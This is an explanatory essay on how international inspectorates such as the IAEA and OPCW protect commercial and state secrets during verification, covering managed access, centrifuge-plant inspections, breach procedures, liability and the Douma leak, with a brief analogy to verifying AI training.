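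### Should the agency report how well inspections went?

Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, argued that governments used to have a better way to judge the agency's inspections. In *A Return to Transparent Safeguards Reporting* (2017), a paper for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, he complained that the Safeguards Implementation Report had come to contain more about money and less about whether inspections met their goals.

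The report for 2000 covered 276 facilities with material that could go into a weapon without further enrichment or time in a reactor. Inspectors aimed to do enough checking to conclude that nobody had diverted roughly a bomb's worth of material, and to do it often enough to catch a sudden diversion in time. They fully met the first goal at 88% of these facilities and the second at 85%. The report explained each failure without naming the plant or the country.

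By 2010 the report gave one combined result for each type of plant and less analysis of the failures. The report for 2015 gave no results. Governments could learn from it that inspectors had carried out 81 inspections and spent 567 person-days at five enrichment plants in one group of countries, but not whether this was enough.

Heinonen accepted that part of the change had a technical cause. The agency had moved from uniform criteria for each type of plant to a separate plan for each country, which made the old tables harder to produce. But the agency still sets targets and checks whether it has met them. According to its 2025 report, the results go to senior managers in the safeguards department.

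The agency has been more open about its methods, though governments cannot learn how often its inspections fall short. After several governments questioned the country-by-country approach in 2013, the secretariat held six technical meetings and wrote a long paper to explain it. When it revised the procedure more recently, it consulted 25 Board members. The agency's public report for 2025 describes how it estimates the time a country would need to obtain material for a bomb, and how it uses that estimate to decide where to inspect most.

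Iran has made the fullest case against disclosure. In its 2021 letter, it pointed out that paragraph 5 lets the Board have specific information only "to the extent necessary", and allows summaries to be published only if the state agrees. It argued that Board reports gave quantities in grams and construction details, although its arrangements with the agency allowed the publication of only a list of facilities and amounts in a unit that adjusts uranium for its enrichment. It also argued that IAEA membership alone should not entitle a government to another country's secrets, and that states will cooperate less if they can't trust the agency to protect their secrets.

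Iran has an interest in less reporting about Iran, but its reading of the text is reasonable where a report contains details that the Board doesn't need. The Board does need some specifics to decide whether a country is keeping its promises, and in November 2025 it stressed that it needed continued reporting with objective technical information.

Heinonen's proposal largely avoids this conflict, because figures on how often inspectors met their goals contain no designs, production data or customer names. But the figures may expose individual plants of the rarest kinds. The 2000 report covered only four reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel, and inspectors fully met the first goal at three of them. A specialist could probably guess which plant was the exception, and its owner might face suspicion even though a missed goal is not evidence of diversion. The agency could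 reduce this risk by combining the smallest categories.

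## How plant secrets are protected during inspections

A declaration leaves out most of a plant's secrets, but an inspector in the plant may see them. Part C of the OPCW's Confidentiality Annex therefore covers what inspectors may look at, write down and take home. The host government may take whatever measures it considers necessary to protect confidentiality, as long as it still demonstrates that it is complying with the treaty. The inspectors must work in the least intrusive way that lets them do the job effectively and on time.

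### An inspection at Calder Inks

Suppose OPCW inspectors visit Calder Inks, the fictional thiodiglycol maker in Ohio, to check its declaration. The company wants to protect its process, its customer list and a new ink it is developing in a workshop next door.

The facility agreement settles many questions before the inspectors arrive. Under the annex, it must specify:

- which areas they may enter, and how much inspecting they may do there;
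- which records they may read;
- how they will take and analyse samples;
- which instruments they may use;
- how the plant will store confidential information on site.

The agreement should also specify, as far as possible, the sensitivity of the papers kept at the plant. If a site has no agreement, under OPCW policy inspectors should encourage the government to choose classification categories during the visit.

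At the briefing before the inspection, the inspectors, the government and the company discuss how much access each inspector will have. They could agree, for instance, that only the inspector who audits sales will read the customer list. The government may also point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection, such as an ink workshop. The government can propose further protections at any stage, and the inspectors have to consider them.

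The inspectors then read the process diagram and the customer list, and leave both at the plant. If an engineer mentions the recipe for the new ink, the inspectors may not write it down or repeat it, even to each other. If they learn something sensitive that nobody has classified, they must treat it as Highly Protected, the strictest category, unless the government specifies otherwise. This default is useful because people often reveal secrets in conversation or through an open door, without thinking about classification.

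Before they leave, the inspectors give the host a list and copies of the material they have gathered. Under the policy, anything missing from this set is presumed irrelevant to the inspection, and the inspectors must return it or destroy it under the host's supervision. They may take information the host considers confidential off the site only if the host consents or has received a copy. If a secret leaks later, Calder Inks can therefore ask its government whether the inspectors took it away on paper, though the copies can't show what the inspectors remember.

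The inspection report may contain only facts relevant to compliance. For example, it could state that the plant's stocks and production records matched the declaration, without describing the reactor. If necessary, the secretariat must make the information less sensitive before it sends the report to anyone other than the inspected government.

### Dust, clothes and samples

The OPCW policy defines information so broadly that an inspector's overalls can count. A trace of catalyst on a sleeve could tell a chemist something about the process, even if the inspector never asked about it. The policy lists several precautions:

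- cleaning the equipment again;
- changing clothes before or after a particular task;
- leaving personal belongings outside an area;
- sending equipment to the OPCW under a joint seal, so that a representative of the host can watch staff decontaminate it;
- leaving detachable parts at the plant if they carry unrelated confidential information;
- leaving the whole instrument behind, if nothing else will work.

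A host could use these rules to obstruct an inspection, for instance by insisting on keeping an expensive instrument. The policy therefore forbids abuse of the precautions, which must not delay the inspectors' work or violate the legal immunity of their equipment.

A sample can contain secrets that nobody can remove from it. For example, a jar of thiodiglycol may contain by-products and traces of other substances that reveal how the company made it. The policy lists samples and the results of their analysis as examples of Highly Protected information. If samples go to an outside laboratory, the government is told when the laboratory has destroyed them or returned them to the OPCW. The policy also requires the rules for this work to address the risk that a test for compliance will reveal other secrets.

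### What the host cannot hide

Suppose the inspectors find 60 tonnes more thiodiglycol in the tanks than the records account for. The American government could argue that the figure would help a competitor, and could choose a high classification for it. But if the inspectors still maintain after full consultation that the figure is relevant to compliance, the government can't object to them including it in their preliminary findings.

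The host is in a stronger position before the inspectors have seen anything. Inspectors must respect a refusal to show them sensitive information if the refusal is consistent with the state's rights and obligations. But they can't easily judge whether a locked workshop is relevant to the inspection if they have never been inside.

The treaty protects secrets through managed access, which lets inspectors check compliance while sensitive equipment or documents stay hidden. It is used mainly in challenge inspections, which one member can request if it suspects another of breaking the treaty. The treaty's Annex on Implementation and Verification suggests covering equipment, switching off computers, letting inspectors choose a sample of rooms at random, and testing only for the presence or absence of listed chemicals. A host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to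 resolve the suspicion in another way.

Calder Inks could, for example, cover its benches and let an inspector take a sample from the workshop floor. Finding thiodiglycol would prove little, since the company uses it in ink, but the inspectors could learn what they need to know by testing for mustard gas, which wouldn't reveal the recipe.

The government that requested a challenge inspection may send an observer if the host agrees, and the observer may see confidential information. A company with competitors in the observer's country could reasonably worry about this. Under OPCW policy, the observer's government is responsible for the observer's conduct and must have effective penalties for a leak.

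### Behind the door of the cascade hall

The IAEA's hardest commercial case is the centrifuge plant, which enriches uranium for reactor fuel. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form needed for reactors and bombs. Centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to separate the lighter uranium-235 from the rest. Pipes connect many centrifuges into a cascade, and each stage slightly raises the proportion of uranium-235. Reactor fuel is usually enriched to about 5%. Uranium enriched to 20% or more counts as highly enriched, and the IAEA treats it as directly usable in weapons.

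An operator could rearrange the pipes in a cascade to make highly enriched uranium, so inspectors want to see them. But the pipes run between the centrifuges, whose design is the company's most valuable secret.

The operators of Almelo, a uranium enrichment plant in the Netherlands, at first refused to let inspectors into the halls. A former IAEA negotiator described the result as "All hell breaks loose" in *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, an interview for PNNL, an American national laboratory. He said inspectors who stayed outside couldn't give any assurance that the plant was not diverting uranium or enriching it too far.

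*The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017), a history based on government documents, reports that disagreements over access had delayed a common approach to inspections for more than a decade. The project was an attempt to end these disagreements. It brought together the United States, Japan, Australia, the United Kingdom, West Germany and the Netherlands, along with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. The United Kingdom, West Germany and the Netherlands jointly owned the enrichment company Urenco but struggled to agree among themselves. By late 1981, the British and West Germans feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors over the plant at Almelo.

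In the American contribution, *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981) considered 290 combinations of instruments, locations and procedures for inspecting a plant in Ohio with limited access, and reduced them to ten candidates. In one approach, plant staff would carry the IAEA's sealed radiation detectors around the hall while the inspector waited outside. The inspector would then need to confirm where each detector had been and whether the staff had used it properly, which Gordon and colleagues warned might not be practicable. They also did not think such substitutes would work for checking the layout of the pipes, which an inspector had to see.

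The project finally settled on letting inspectors into the cascade halls for occasional visits. *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) describes the terms. Operators agreed to open the halls within two hours of a request, which could come during a routine inspection or without warning. For plants of up to a certain size, the project expected inspectors to enter the halls 4 to 12 times a year. They would also visit the areas outside the halls 12 to 15 times a year to check the amounts of uranium entering and leaving the plant. Two hours is enough time for the operator to cover some equipment, but probably not to rebuild a cascade.

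Inside the hall, inspectors would use a "go/no-go" test, according to *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*. The instrument only had to show whether the uranium gas the plant produced was enriched to less than 20%. A yes-or-no result reveals very little, while precise readings from different parts of a cascade could help a competitor work out how well the machines performed. The project also wanted the same rules for every country with the technology, so that no company would gain from lighter inspections at home.

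According to an IAEA guide for designers of enrichment plants, inspectors look for added valves, unexpected places to feed in or withdraw uranium, and undocumented pipes leaving the area. They may follow a fixed route from which they can see the pipes but not the secret equipment. Plants may use curtains or covers only where keeping inspectors out of a location would not protect the secret well enough. Sensitive design papers can stay in a storeroom at the plant under two seals, one from the IAEA and one from the state, so that neither can open the room without the other noticing.

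A state can also ask for a separate accounting area around a secret step in the process. Inspectors then measure the uranium entering and leaving that area, and don't need to know what happens inside it.

### Brazil's screens at Resende

In 2004, Brazil wanted to hide more of a new enrichment plant than the IAEA usually allowed. A state-owned company was preparing to open the plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, with centrifuges designed by the navy. The Arms Control Association reported at the time that inspectors who visited early that year found parts of the site and its equipment concealed. Its later article, *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005), describes a dispute that lasted for months.

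Brazil claimed that its centrifuges were up to 30% more efficient than earlier ones. According to MercoPress' *Nuclear plant inspectors in Brazil* (2004), the science minister, Eduardo Campos, attributed this to an electromagnetic device designed by Brazilian engineers. *Brazil as Litmus Test*, by Squassoni and Fite, attributes it to each machine having two magnetic bearings instead of one. Brazil was reportedly worried that two hours would not be long enough to cover the equipment before an inspection, so it wanted to keep it screened.

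Brazil offered to let inspectors test the uranium entering and leaving the plant, and the area around it, but the IAEA wanted to see the centrifuges too. A spokesperson told the Arms Control Association that inspectors needed to see them to be "absolutely sure" that nobody could divert nuclear technology from the plant. Tests of the declared uranium would not reveal an extra pipe behind a screen, so inspectors had to see the connections between the machines. They did not need to see the bearings.

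The two sides tried out a compromise on 19 October, when three inspectors toured the plant under agreed restrictions. The visit was partly to find out whether the restrictions would impede their work, according to Dawn's *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant* (2004). The inspectors reportedly saw the pipes and valves but not other parts of the centrifuges. Another team came on 16–18 November to verify the plant's design, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brazil, IAEA Reportedly Reach Pact*, but Brazil still refused full visual access. On 25 November the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, announced an agreement in principle, which he said would allow "credible inspections" while protecting commercial secrets.

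According to Squassoni and Fite, Brazil could keep the bearings covered in the plant's first module, a group of four cascades, but had to redesign the machines' casings for later modules. The new casings would presumably hide the bearings, so Brazil would not need a screen that also hid the pipes. In return, the IAEA would add surveillance and other controls where uranium gas entered and left the cascades.

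The secrecy hurt Brazil politically. Iran's hidden enrichment programme had recently come to light, and *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* (2004), a critical article in *Science*, warned that the outcome would set a precedent for Iran and others. Rumours also persisted that Brazil was hiding a design it had secretly obtained from Urenco or Pakistan. Squassoni and Fite nevertheless saw no reason to doubt Brazil's basic commitment to staying free of nuclear weapons.

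The compromise has evidently not stopped inspectors from working in Brazil. ABACC, the joint Brazilian–Argentine inspectorate, reported in its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) that it and the IAEA had successfully carried out inspections in the two countries, some unannounced. In December 2025, ABACC held a course, partly at Resende, that trained six of its own inspectors and six from the IAEA to inspect Brazil's enrichment plants.

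### Answering one question and no others

In the cascade halls and at Resende, inspectors chose measurements that showed whether the plant was complying but revealed little else. Managed access allows them to do the same at chemical plants. A test for mustard gas doesn't reveal an ink recipe, and a test for 20% enrichment doesn't reveal how a centrifuge works. An agency that wanted to check AI training without seeing the model would need similar measurements.

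The technique fails if the inspectors ask too narrow a question. A test for listed chemicals would miss a new, unlisted nerve agent. The 20% test can't detect a plant that secretly makes extra reactor-grade uranium, which another plant could enrich further for a bomb. The Hexapartite project did not deal with such undeclared uranium, and Boyer and colleagues found that the IAEA began to address the problem in earnest only in 2005.

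They calculated how many random visits it would take to catch such a plant. In their example, an operator has understated the plant's capacity by 20% and uses the hidden part to make low-enriched uranium containing 75 kilograms of uranium-235, the amount the IAEA wants to be able to detect. This takes 19 days. The operator avoids the annual stocktaking, which leaves 351 days to choose from, so a random visit has a chance of 19 in 351, or about 5%, of falling on a day when the undeclared cylinders are connected. The chance that at least one of *r* visits does so is:

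P = 1 − (1 − 19/351)^r

Four visits give a chance of about 20%, and it takes 13 to reach the IAEA's target of 50%. Both figures hold only if the inspectors notice the extra cylinders. Boyer and colleagues proposed video surveillance to stop an operator from removing them between the announcement of a visit and the inspectors' arrival.

The secrecy at Resende mattered because outsiders who don't know how efficient a centrifuge is can't easily tell whether its owner has understated the plant's capacity. Squassoni and Fite noted that the efficiency of the Brazilian machines was unknown because of the secrecy. The extra controls on the gas entering and leaving the cascades reduce this problem, since any undeclared enriched uranium has to come out of the cascades somewhere. But measuring the gas could not settle the rumours about who had designed the machines, and the screens would hide a stolen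 design as well as an original one.

Larger plants are harder to check with occasional visits because they can make a bomb's worth of material faster. *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Inspection Frequency and Remote Monitoring Issues* (Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues, 2010) concluded that unannounced visits could reliably detect the production of highly enriched uranium only if making enough for a bomb took about 20 to 30 days. Only small plants are likely to be that slow. For large plants, the paper recommended instruments that run continuously without an inspector present.

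Continuous measurements create a new risk for the company because they could reveal how the plant runs from day to day. One solution is to send only a coloured signal to Vienna each day. Green would mean everything was working normally, while yellow, orange and red would mean increasingly serious losses of data. The full inspection data would be sent less often.

However, a green light does not give inspectors the data they need to confirm that the instruments worked properly. At the largest plant in the 2010 analysis, a single failure could also let about 96 cylinders of uranium pass through unchecked if the system sent its data weekly, and several times as many if it sent its data monthly.

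## Who is punished and who pays when a secret leaks

A company whose secret leaks from the OPCW has to go through its own government to demand an investigation or claim compensation from the organisation. The person who leaked the secret may lose a job or a benefit, but a court can try an OPCW official for an official act only if the Director-General allows it.

Suppose that two years after the inspection of Calder Inks in Ohio, a foreign competitor called Marlo Colours, also fictional, opens a thiodiglycol plant. The plant uses Calder's catalyst and follows Calder's steps in the same order. One of the inspectors who studied Calder's process diagram has left the OPCW and now advises Marlo.

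### What the inspector promised

The American government knew in advance that this inspector might see Calder's secrets, because the OPCW has to give 30 days' notice of such clearances. For inspectors, notice that the OPCW proposes to designate them for inspections meets this requirement. The OPCW's *Staff Regulations and Interim Staff Rules* required the clearance to specify the scope of access, as the inspector's position description did, and required performance reviews to consider how well the inspector protected secrets.

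An inspector's duty of confidentiality has no end date. Paragraph 7 of the OPCW's Confidentiality Annex forbids staff to disclose confidential information "even after termination of their functions". Only the secrecy agreement expires, five years after employment ends, and a good chemical process can easily stay valuable for longer. Everyone signs the same standard agreement, according to the OPCW's *Technical Secretariat (Article VIII(D))* (2015). An inspector who left seven years ago still has a duty under the treaty and the staff regulations, but is no longer bound by the agreement. This could matter in court, because under OPCW policy, the Director-General is to check whether the agreement would be useful in legal action.

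The staff regulations also forbid employees to use unpublished information for private advantage, or to publish anything based on it without the Director-General's written approval. Employees must promptly report any attempt by a government or company to persuade them to break their duty of loyalty.

The rules on conflicts of interest are looser. Staff must disclose a financial interest in any business they deal with officially, but shares count only if they give substantial control. An inspector could own a few shares in Calder or Marlo without disclosing them under this rule. Part B of the annex, which covers staff conduct, doesn't restrict where inspectors may work after they leave. Taking the job at Marlo didn't breach confidentiality, though describing Calder's process there would.

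The IAEA's staff rules are very similar to the OPCW's, and its *Provisional Staff Regulations of the Agency* (1975) described the duty of discretion in almost the same words. The main difference is that IAEA employees sign a second confidentiality undertaking when they leave. This seems a sensible precaution, because it reminds them of their duty just as they are about to look for other work.

### How an investigation starts

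Calder can send its suspicions to the OPCW, but this doesn't oblige anyone to act. Under the OPCW policy, the Director-General must investigate if a member state alleges a breach, or if there is "sufficient indication" that someone has broken the rules, which means that specific facts support a reasonable belief that it happened. The Director-General would decide whether Calder's letter contained such facts.

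Calder's better option is to persuade the State Department, which is the American National Authority, to make the allegation in writing. If possible, the letter should specify what leaked, when and where, and what damage it has done or could do.

The policy distinguishes between a breach and a violation. A breach includes any unauthorised disclosure of OPCW information, even if it was accidental and did no harm. A violation is a failure to follow the handling rules that creates a clear risk of disclosure. An analyst who leaves a Highly Protected report in an unlocked meeting room overnight commits a violation even if nobody reads it. If a visitor reads it, there has also been a breach. The OPCW can therefore punish carelessness without proving that information was disclosed.

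### The four steps

The process starts with an investigation, which the Director-General directs personally but may ask a senior official to carry out. The Director-General must immediately inform the states and staff involved, then decide whether there is a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to support a finding if it proves true. If there isn't, the Director-General can close the case. If there is, and the breach affects a state's interests, the Director-General notifies the Executive Council, the smaller group of member states that supervises the OPCW between conferences. The Director-General opened such an investigation in 2019, after documents about a suspected chemical attack in Syria leaked.

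Investigators can examine OPCW records, interview staff in confidence and ask governments how they handled the information. They can also consult company representatives, but only those a government nominates. If nominated, Calder's engineers could explain why Marlo's process is unlikely to be a coincidence.

The records may not help much in this case. The process diagram never left Ohio, so there is no log in The Hague of who opened it. The list of material that the inspectors took away would show that they didn't take a copy. If the inspector memorised the process, the best evidence is probably at Marlo, where the OPCW has no power to search. The policy requires states and current staff, but not former staff, to cooperate as far as possible.

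The second step, interim action, limits further damage while the investigation continues. The Director-General can take away a suspect's access to certain information, remove some of their duties or suspend them. Under the staff rules, a suspension should normally last no more than three months and be with pay unless the circumstances are exceptional. None of these measures applies to the former inspector, but the Director-General could ask Marlo's government for help, with the Executive Council's approval if necessary.

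The third step is a report in two versions. The full version sets out the facts and goes to those directly involved, including the accused and the government that made the allegation. Other member states can ask for a version without the confidential material, and the Director-General summarises it in the annual report on confidentiality. The policy doesn't give the injured company a right to either version, so Calder would depend on the US government to tell it what the investigation found.

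A report that finds a breach must assess its seriousness, based on whether the person acted deliberately, which rules or agreements they broke, how much damage resulted or could result, and whether anyone gained from it. Selling a process to a competitor would be serious on every count. If the report finds no breach, it should clear the accused. If the investigation takes more than three months, the Director-General should send the government a progress report explaining the delay.

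The fourth step is the response, which can include discipline, court proceedings, changes to the OPCW's own rules, or action against a member state that appears responsible.

The breach procedure depends heavily on the Director-General, who opens and directs the investigation, writes the report and chooses the punishment, even though the organisation's reputation suffers if the report finds a leak. It also has no separate route for cases where the Director-General is the suspect. The IAEA's 1975 regulations dealt with part of this problem by letting the Board of Governors waive the Director General's immunity.

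Because the IAEA hasn't published its detailed confidentiality rules, a nuclear company can't compare its breach procedure with the OPCW's step by step.

### What the OPCW can do to its staff

The OPCW's disciplinary measures for serving staff are:

- a written censure from the Director-General;
- the loss of one or more steps on the salary scale;
- a delay before the next salary step;
- suspension without pay;
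- demotion;
- dismissal, with or without notice.

A serious breach of the confidentiality policy counts as serious misconduct, for which the Director-General can dismiss a staff member immediately and without a termination payment. In other cases, the Director-General normally has to consult a disciplinary committee first. The committee has three members, including one elected by the staff, and tries to give its advice within four weeks. The staff member can appeal.

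The policy allows only three measures against former staff: a written censure, a ban on working for the OPCW again, and the loss of financial or other entitlements, such as those connected with the OPCW's Provident Fund. The Director-General can impose these measures without consulting the committee.

The first two sanctions would hardly worry someone who already has a well-paid job at Marlo. The third could be expensive, but only if the OPCW still owes the person something. The staff rules now refer to the United Nations pension fund and list participation in the Provident Fund among the transitional measures. The policy doesn't specify whether the Director-General could take away a pension held by another organisation, but it seems doubtful. So the OPCW has much weaker sanctions against former inspectors, who are free to work for a competitor.

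### When an official can stand trial

International officials have immunity so that governments can't use their courts to put pressure on them. Under the staff regulations, the immunity exists for the organisation's benefit and doesn't excuse breaking the law. Waiving immunity lets a national court try the official.

The treaty allows the Director-General to waive a staff member's immunity "in cases of serious breaches". The OPCW policy lets the Director-General consider a waiver only if the breach is serious, the investigation has established that the staff member was responsible, and the breach has caused damage. Even then, the Director-General may refuse, and the staff member can challenge a decision to waive.

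The damage condition may be hard to meet. An inspector caught before handing a diagram to a buyer could be fired but would probably keep immunity. Damage from a stolen process can also take years to appear, because the competitor has to build a plant before it can take any customers. A company that complains early may therefore have no losses to show, and if it waits for them, the evidence may be gone.

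Immunity may not be an obstacle in Calder's case. Under the policy, former staff may keep immunity for what they did during their service, so it probably doesn't apply if the inspector first described the process after joining Marlo. Calder would need a waiver if the inspector gave Marlo the information while still working for the OPCW.

A prosecutor also needs a law that makes the disclosure a crime, and a court with jurisdiction over the suspect. The OPCW has no court of its own. Its policy calls for legal proceedings after a waiver if the Director-General or an affected state asks for them, but each country decides whether its law applies. If the suspect lives in a country outside the treaty, the Director-General can ask the member states for permission to encourage that country to act.

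The United States has such a law, the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 (U.S. Code, *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*). An American official who wilfully discloses a company's confidential information, knowing that this is illegal, faces up to five years in prison and may have to forfeit property. The act applies the same provisions to employees of the OPCW's secretariat. It doesn't make carelessness a crime, so an inspector who lost a notebook would face only internal discipline.

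Penalties vary widely between countries. Tanzman and Kellman reported in 2000 that South Africa's maximum sentence was ten years, five times Britain's. They suggested that countries could fine OPCW staff for wrongful disclosure, but only if the staff's immunity was waived.

### The Confidentiality Commission

If the American government disagrees with a finding of no breach and consultation doesn't settle the matter, it can take the case to the Confidentiality Commission, a group of 20 experts who consider disputes over breaches of confidentiality. The Director-General can also ask the commission to meet if an investigation stalls.

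Each member state may nominate one of its citizens. The regional groups choose four people from each of the OPCW's five regions, and the annual conference of member states appoints them, initially for two years. They may have backgrounds in the chemical industry, military or data security, law or settling disputes. They serve as individuals and must withdraw from a case if they have a conflict of interest. They may not hold another OPCW office or have a financial interest linked to the organisation, so they are more independent of the secretariat than the Director-General's investigators are.

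The commission can hear a dispute between a state and the OPCW, a dispute between two states that choose to bring it to the commission, or another confidentiality dispute that the conference refers to it. It can't hear Calder's complaint unless a government takes it up.

The commission first tries to help the two sides settle. It can form a smaller committee to mediate, normally with one member from each region. If the sides agree, the commission certifies the result. If they don't, it writes a report on the facts and recommends next steps, which neither side has to follow. The members try to decide by consensus, but if they can't, they can decide by a two-thirds majority, which is 14 of the 20.

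The commission can make a binding decision only in a dispute between two member states that have agreed to this in advance. If the United States blamed an OPCW inspector for a leak and the OPCW denied it, the commission could therefore mediate and recommend a payment but not order one.

Governments probably preferred a non-binding process because a binding panel would have to examine secret evidence and could order them to pay. But a company gets little from a non-binding report, which goes only to the parties to the dispute.

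### Why the OPCW doesn't pay

Under paragraph 22 of the OPCW's Confidentiality Annex, the organisation "shall not be held liable for any breach of confidentiality" by its staff. The paragraph makes no exception for deliberate leaks or failures of supervision. The legal article *OPCW Responsibility vis-à-vis Breaches of Confidentiality by its Staff* describes the OPCW's rules on staff breaches and on its own responsibility as different from those of other international organisations.

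A practical argument for the exemption is that member states fund the OPCW, so they would have to cover the loss from a stolen secret, including some states whose companies and officials had nothing to do with it. A single stolen process could be worth a large part of the OPCW's budget. Companies might also blame the OPCW whenever a competitor caught up with them.

However, the exemption means that the OPCW pays nothing for a leak that better supervision of its staff would have prevented, and the company that suffers the loss has no influence over that supervision. The inspector is personally responsible but is unlikely to have enough money to compensate a chemical company.

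The OPCW policy leaves compensation to national law, so what a company can recover depends on the country where it operates. The policy suggests only that states and the OPCW could agree on more specific arrangements if they needed them.

### What Calder can claim in the United States

Congress dealt with the problem in the 1998 act by making the American government answerable for OPCW inspectors. The American constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. The act, as published in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, requires courts to treat an inspector's action under the treaty as an action by the United States for a public purpose. Calder can therefore sue the American government in the Court of Federal Claims for the value of the secret the inspector took.

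Calder must first notify the State Department and wait a year before its claim can proceed. During that year the department has to pursue diplomatic and other remedies, such as an OPCW investigation. The year doesn't count towards any deadline for bringing the case.

In court, Calder has to present enough evidence to support a finding that an OPCW official or inspector disclosed or took Calder's information without permission. The government then has to disprove the claim. This helps Calder a great deal, because Calder can't search the OPCW's files or question its staff.

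The court must consider the information's value and significance, whether it was available elsewhere, how far it rested on patents or trade secrets, and whether the technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. Marlo's new plant is useful evidence on the last point. The government could reply that Marlo's chemists worked out the process themselves or analysed Calder's product. Tanzman and Kellman point out that the law doesn't protect a trade secret against legitimate independent discovery.

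The company can also sue in a federal district court for any other legal wrong committed by American officials or OPCW staff in carrying out the treaty. In either type of case, the government can't claim sovereign immunity, the rule that a state can't be sued without its consent.

Congress thus moved the financial risk from the company to the taxpayer. This also gave the US government a reason to press the OPCW to prevent leaks, which partly makes up for the OPCW's exemption from liability.

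The act also protects companies from deliberate disclosure by the American government. If an agency considers it in the national interest to publish confidential information, it normally has to give the company 30 days' notice. The company can object and have a hearing, and the government must announce its decision at least ten days before the planned disclosure. The agency doesn't have to give notice if doing so would harm national security or law enforcement.

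### Recovering the money from those who gained

The act also allows Calder itself to sue Marlo in an American court for acquiring or using the stolen information. A lawsuit would be most useful if Marlo had property or customers in the United States. Otherwise, Calder would probably have to ask a foreign court to enforce the judgment.

If the government has to compensate Calder, the act makes it American policy to recover the whole amount. The Attorney General can seek repayment before an international tribunal or in the courts of the inspector's home country. If that country directed the inspector's actions and refuses to repay the United States, the Attorney General can also sue it in Washington.

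The act backs up these claims with sanctions. Once a court has held the United States liable, the government must sanction the foreign inspector, and any foreign company that knowingly helped or encouraged the inspector to disclose the secret, for at least ten years. It must block their property, stop American banks from lending to them, stop exports of controlled goods to them and refuse landing rights to their aircraft. It can suspend the sanctions if they repay the full amount.

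A foreign government that knowingly encouraged the leak faces at least five years of sanctions, including an end to American arms sales and most aid. The President can waive the sanctions if national security requires it. Leaks by an ally's inspectors might therefore have few consequences for the ally, even if its industry benefited.

The act also bars certain people from entering the United States, including OPCW staff whose wilful leaks the United States had to pay for, anyone who trades in stolen American business information, and the officers and controlling shareholders of companies involved. The ban also covers their spouses and young children. None of these sanctions requires a criminal trial, so the United States could use them even if the Director-General refused to waive the inspector's immunity.

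The American law is strict as written, but every step after Calder's own claim depends on finding the people responsible or their money. The most valuable part of the law for Calder is therefore the right to make the United States pay.

### Leaks by another government

A company in another country may have no comparable claim. Tanzman and Kellman found that many countries treat business secrets as property that the government can't take without compensation. But a court would have to decide whether the government was responsible for a leak by an international inspector, a question the American act settles in the company's favour. In some other countries, the company could sue the person who leaked the secret or the competitor who used it, under ordinary laws on contracts or unfair competition. The main treaties on intellectual property have no special procedure for such disputes.

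Even the American act, which covers claims over what OPCW employees and American officials do, does not cover what officials of other governments do. Dozens of governments receive declarations from the OPCW. If an official of one of them passed information about Calder to Marlo, Calder could not use the act to claim compensation from the United States.

The OPCW's procedure is also weaker here, because the suspected government has to help investigate itself and take legal action against its own official. If it does neither, the Director-General can raise the matter with the Executive Council, and the United States can go to the Confidentiality Commission. Calder's likely loss would be smaller, though, because the redacted declaration would not contain the process diagram.

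## The Douma leaks and other breaches at the OPCW

The OPCW's best-known leak came from an investigation into a suspected chemical attack in Syria and did not involve trade secrets. However, the leaked material was classified under the same categories as company data, and the Director-General used the breach procedure that a company like Calder Inks would depend on.

On 7 April 2018, at least 43 people died in Douma, near Damascus, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Notorious Syria Conspiracy Theory Is Definitively Debunked*. The OPCW sent its Fact-Finding Mission, which establishes whether anyone has used chemical weapons but not who did it. Two yellow gas cylinders became important evidence, one lying on a bed, apparently after crashing through the roof, and the other on a balcony above a hole. The Syrian government was the obvious suspect if they had fallen from the air, because the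 rebels had no aircraft, but the rebels might have staged the attack if someone had put the cylinders there by hand.

In its final report of 1 March 2019, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. In 2023 another OPCW team blamed the Syrian air force.

### An engineering paper appears online

Around 13 May 2019, a group of OPCW critics called the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media published a paper by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector. Henderson thought the cylinders were more likely to have been placed by hand than to have fallen from the air. EA WorldView reported that the paper was dated 27 February, two days before the mission's final report, and marked as a draft for internal review. It was also marked "OPCW Sensitive", which is not one of the OPCW's three confidentiality categories, so readers couldn't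 tell from the label how to handle it.

The OPCW already knew about the paper. Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal's ruling proves them right*, which is very critical of the dissenting inspectors, says officials had told Henderson that the paper raised questions of responsibility, which were outside the mission's mandate, and that he should pass it to the new team that would identify the perpetrators. A briefing by critics, *How the OPCW's investigation of the Douma incident was nobbled*, dismisses this as an excuse. The critics have a point, since the mission's final report also discussed how the cylinders had hit the roofs. But the mission had its own reason to set the paper aside, because it had consulted three independent experts in mechanical engineering, ballistics and metallurgy.

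Two days after the paper appeared, the OPCW suspended Henderson, whose contract was about to end, and escorted him out of its headquarters. In July Fernando Arias, then the Director-General, opened an investigation.

### What the inquiry found

Arias put his deputy in charge of the inquiry and appointed investigators from outside the OPCW. They interviewed 29 people and examined emails and other electronic evidence before the inquiry ended in February 2020. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) calls the two suspects Inspectors A and B to protect their identities, but who they were was already widely known. Inspector A was Henderson, and Inspector B was Brendan Whelan, a chemist who had left the OPCW in August 2018. Both had previously been team leaders at the OPCW, so it knew them well when it rehired them.

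Henderson was not a member of the mission, but he had helped it in Syria and later made an inventory of the Highly Protected information on the cylinders. In July 2018 he contacted companies about an engineering study without permission. The mission's team leader told him to stop contacting outsiders. The next month he recruited university professors to help him and misled them into thinking the OPCW had officially engaged them. After he promised to give the university only open-source material, a senior official who didn't know about the team leader's instruction gave him written authorisation.

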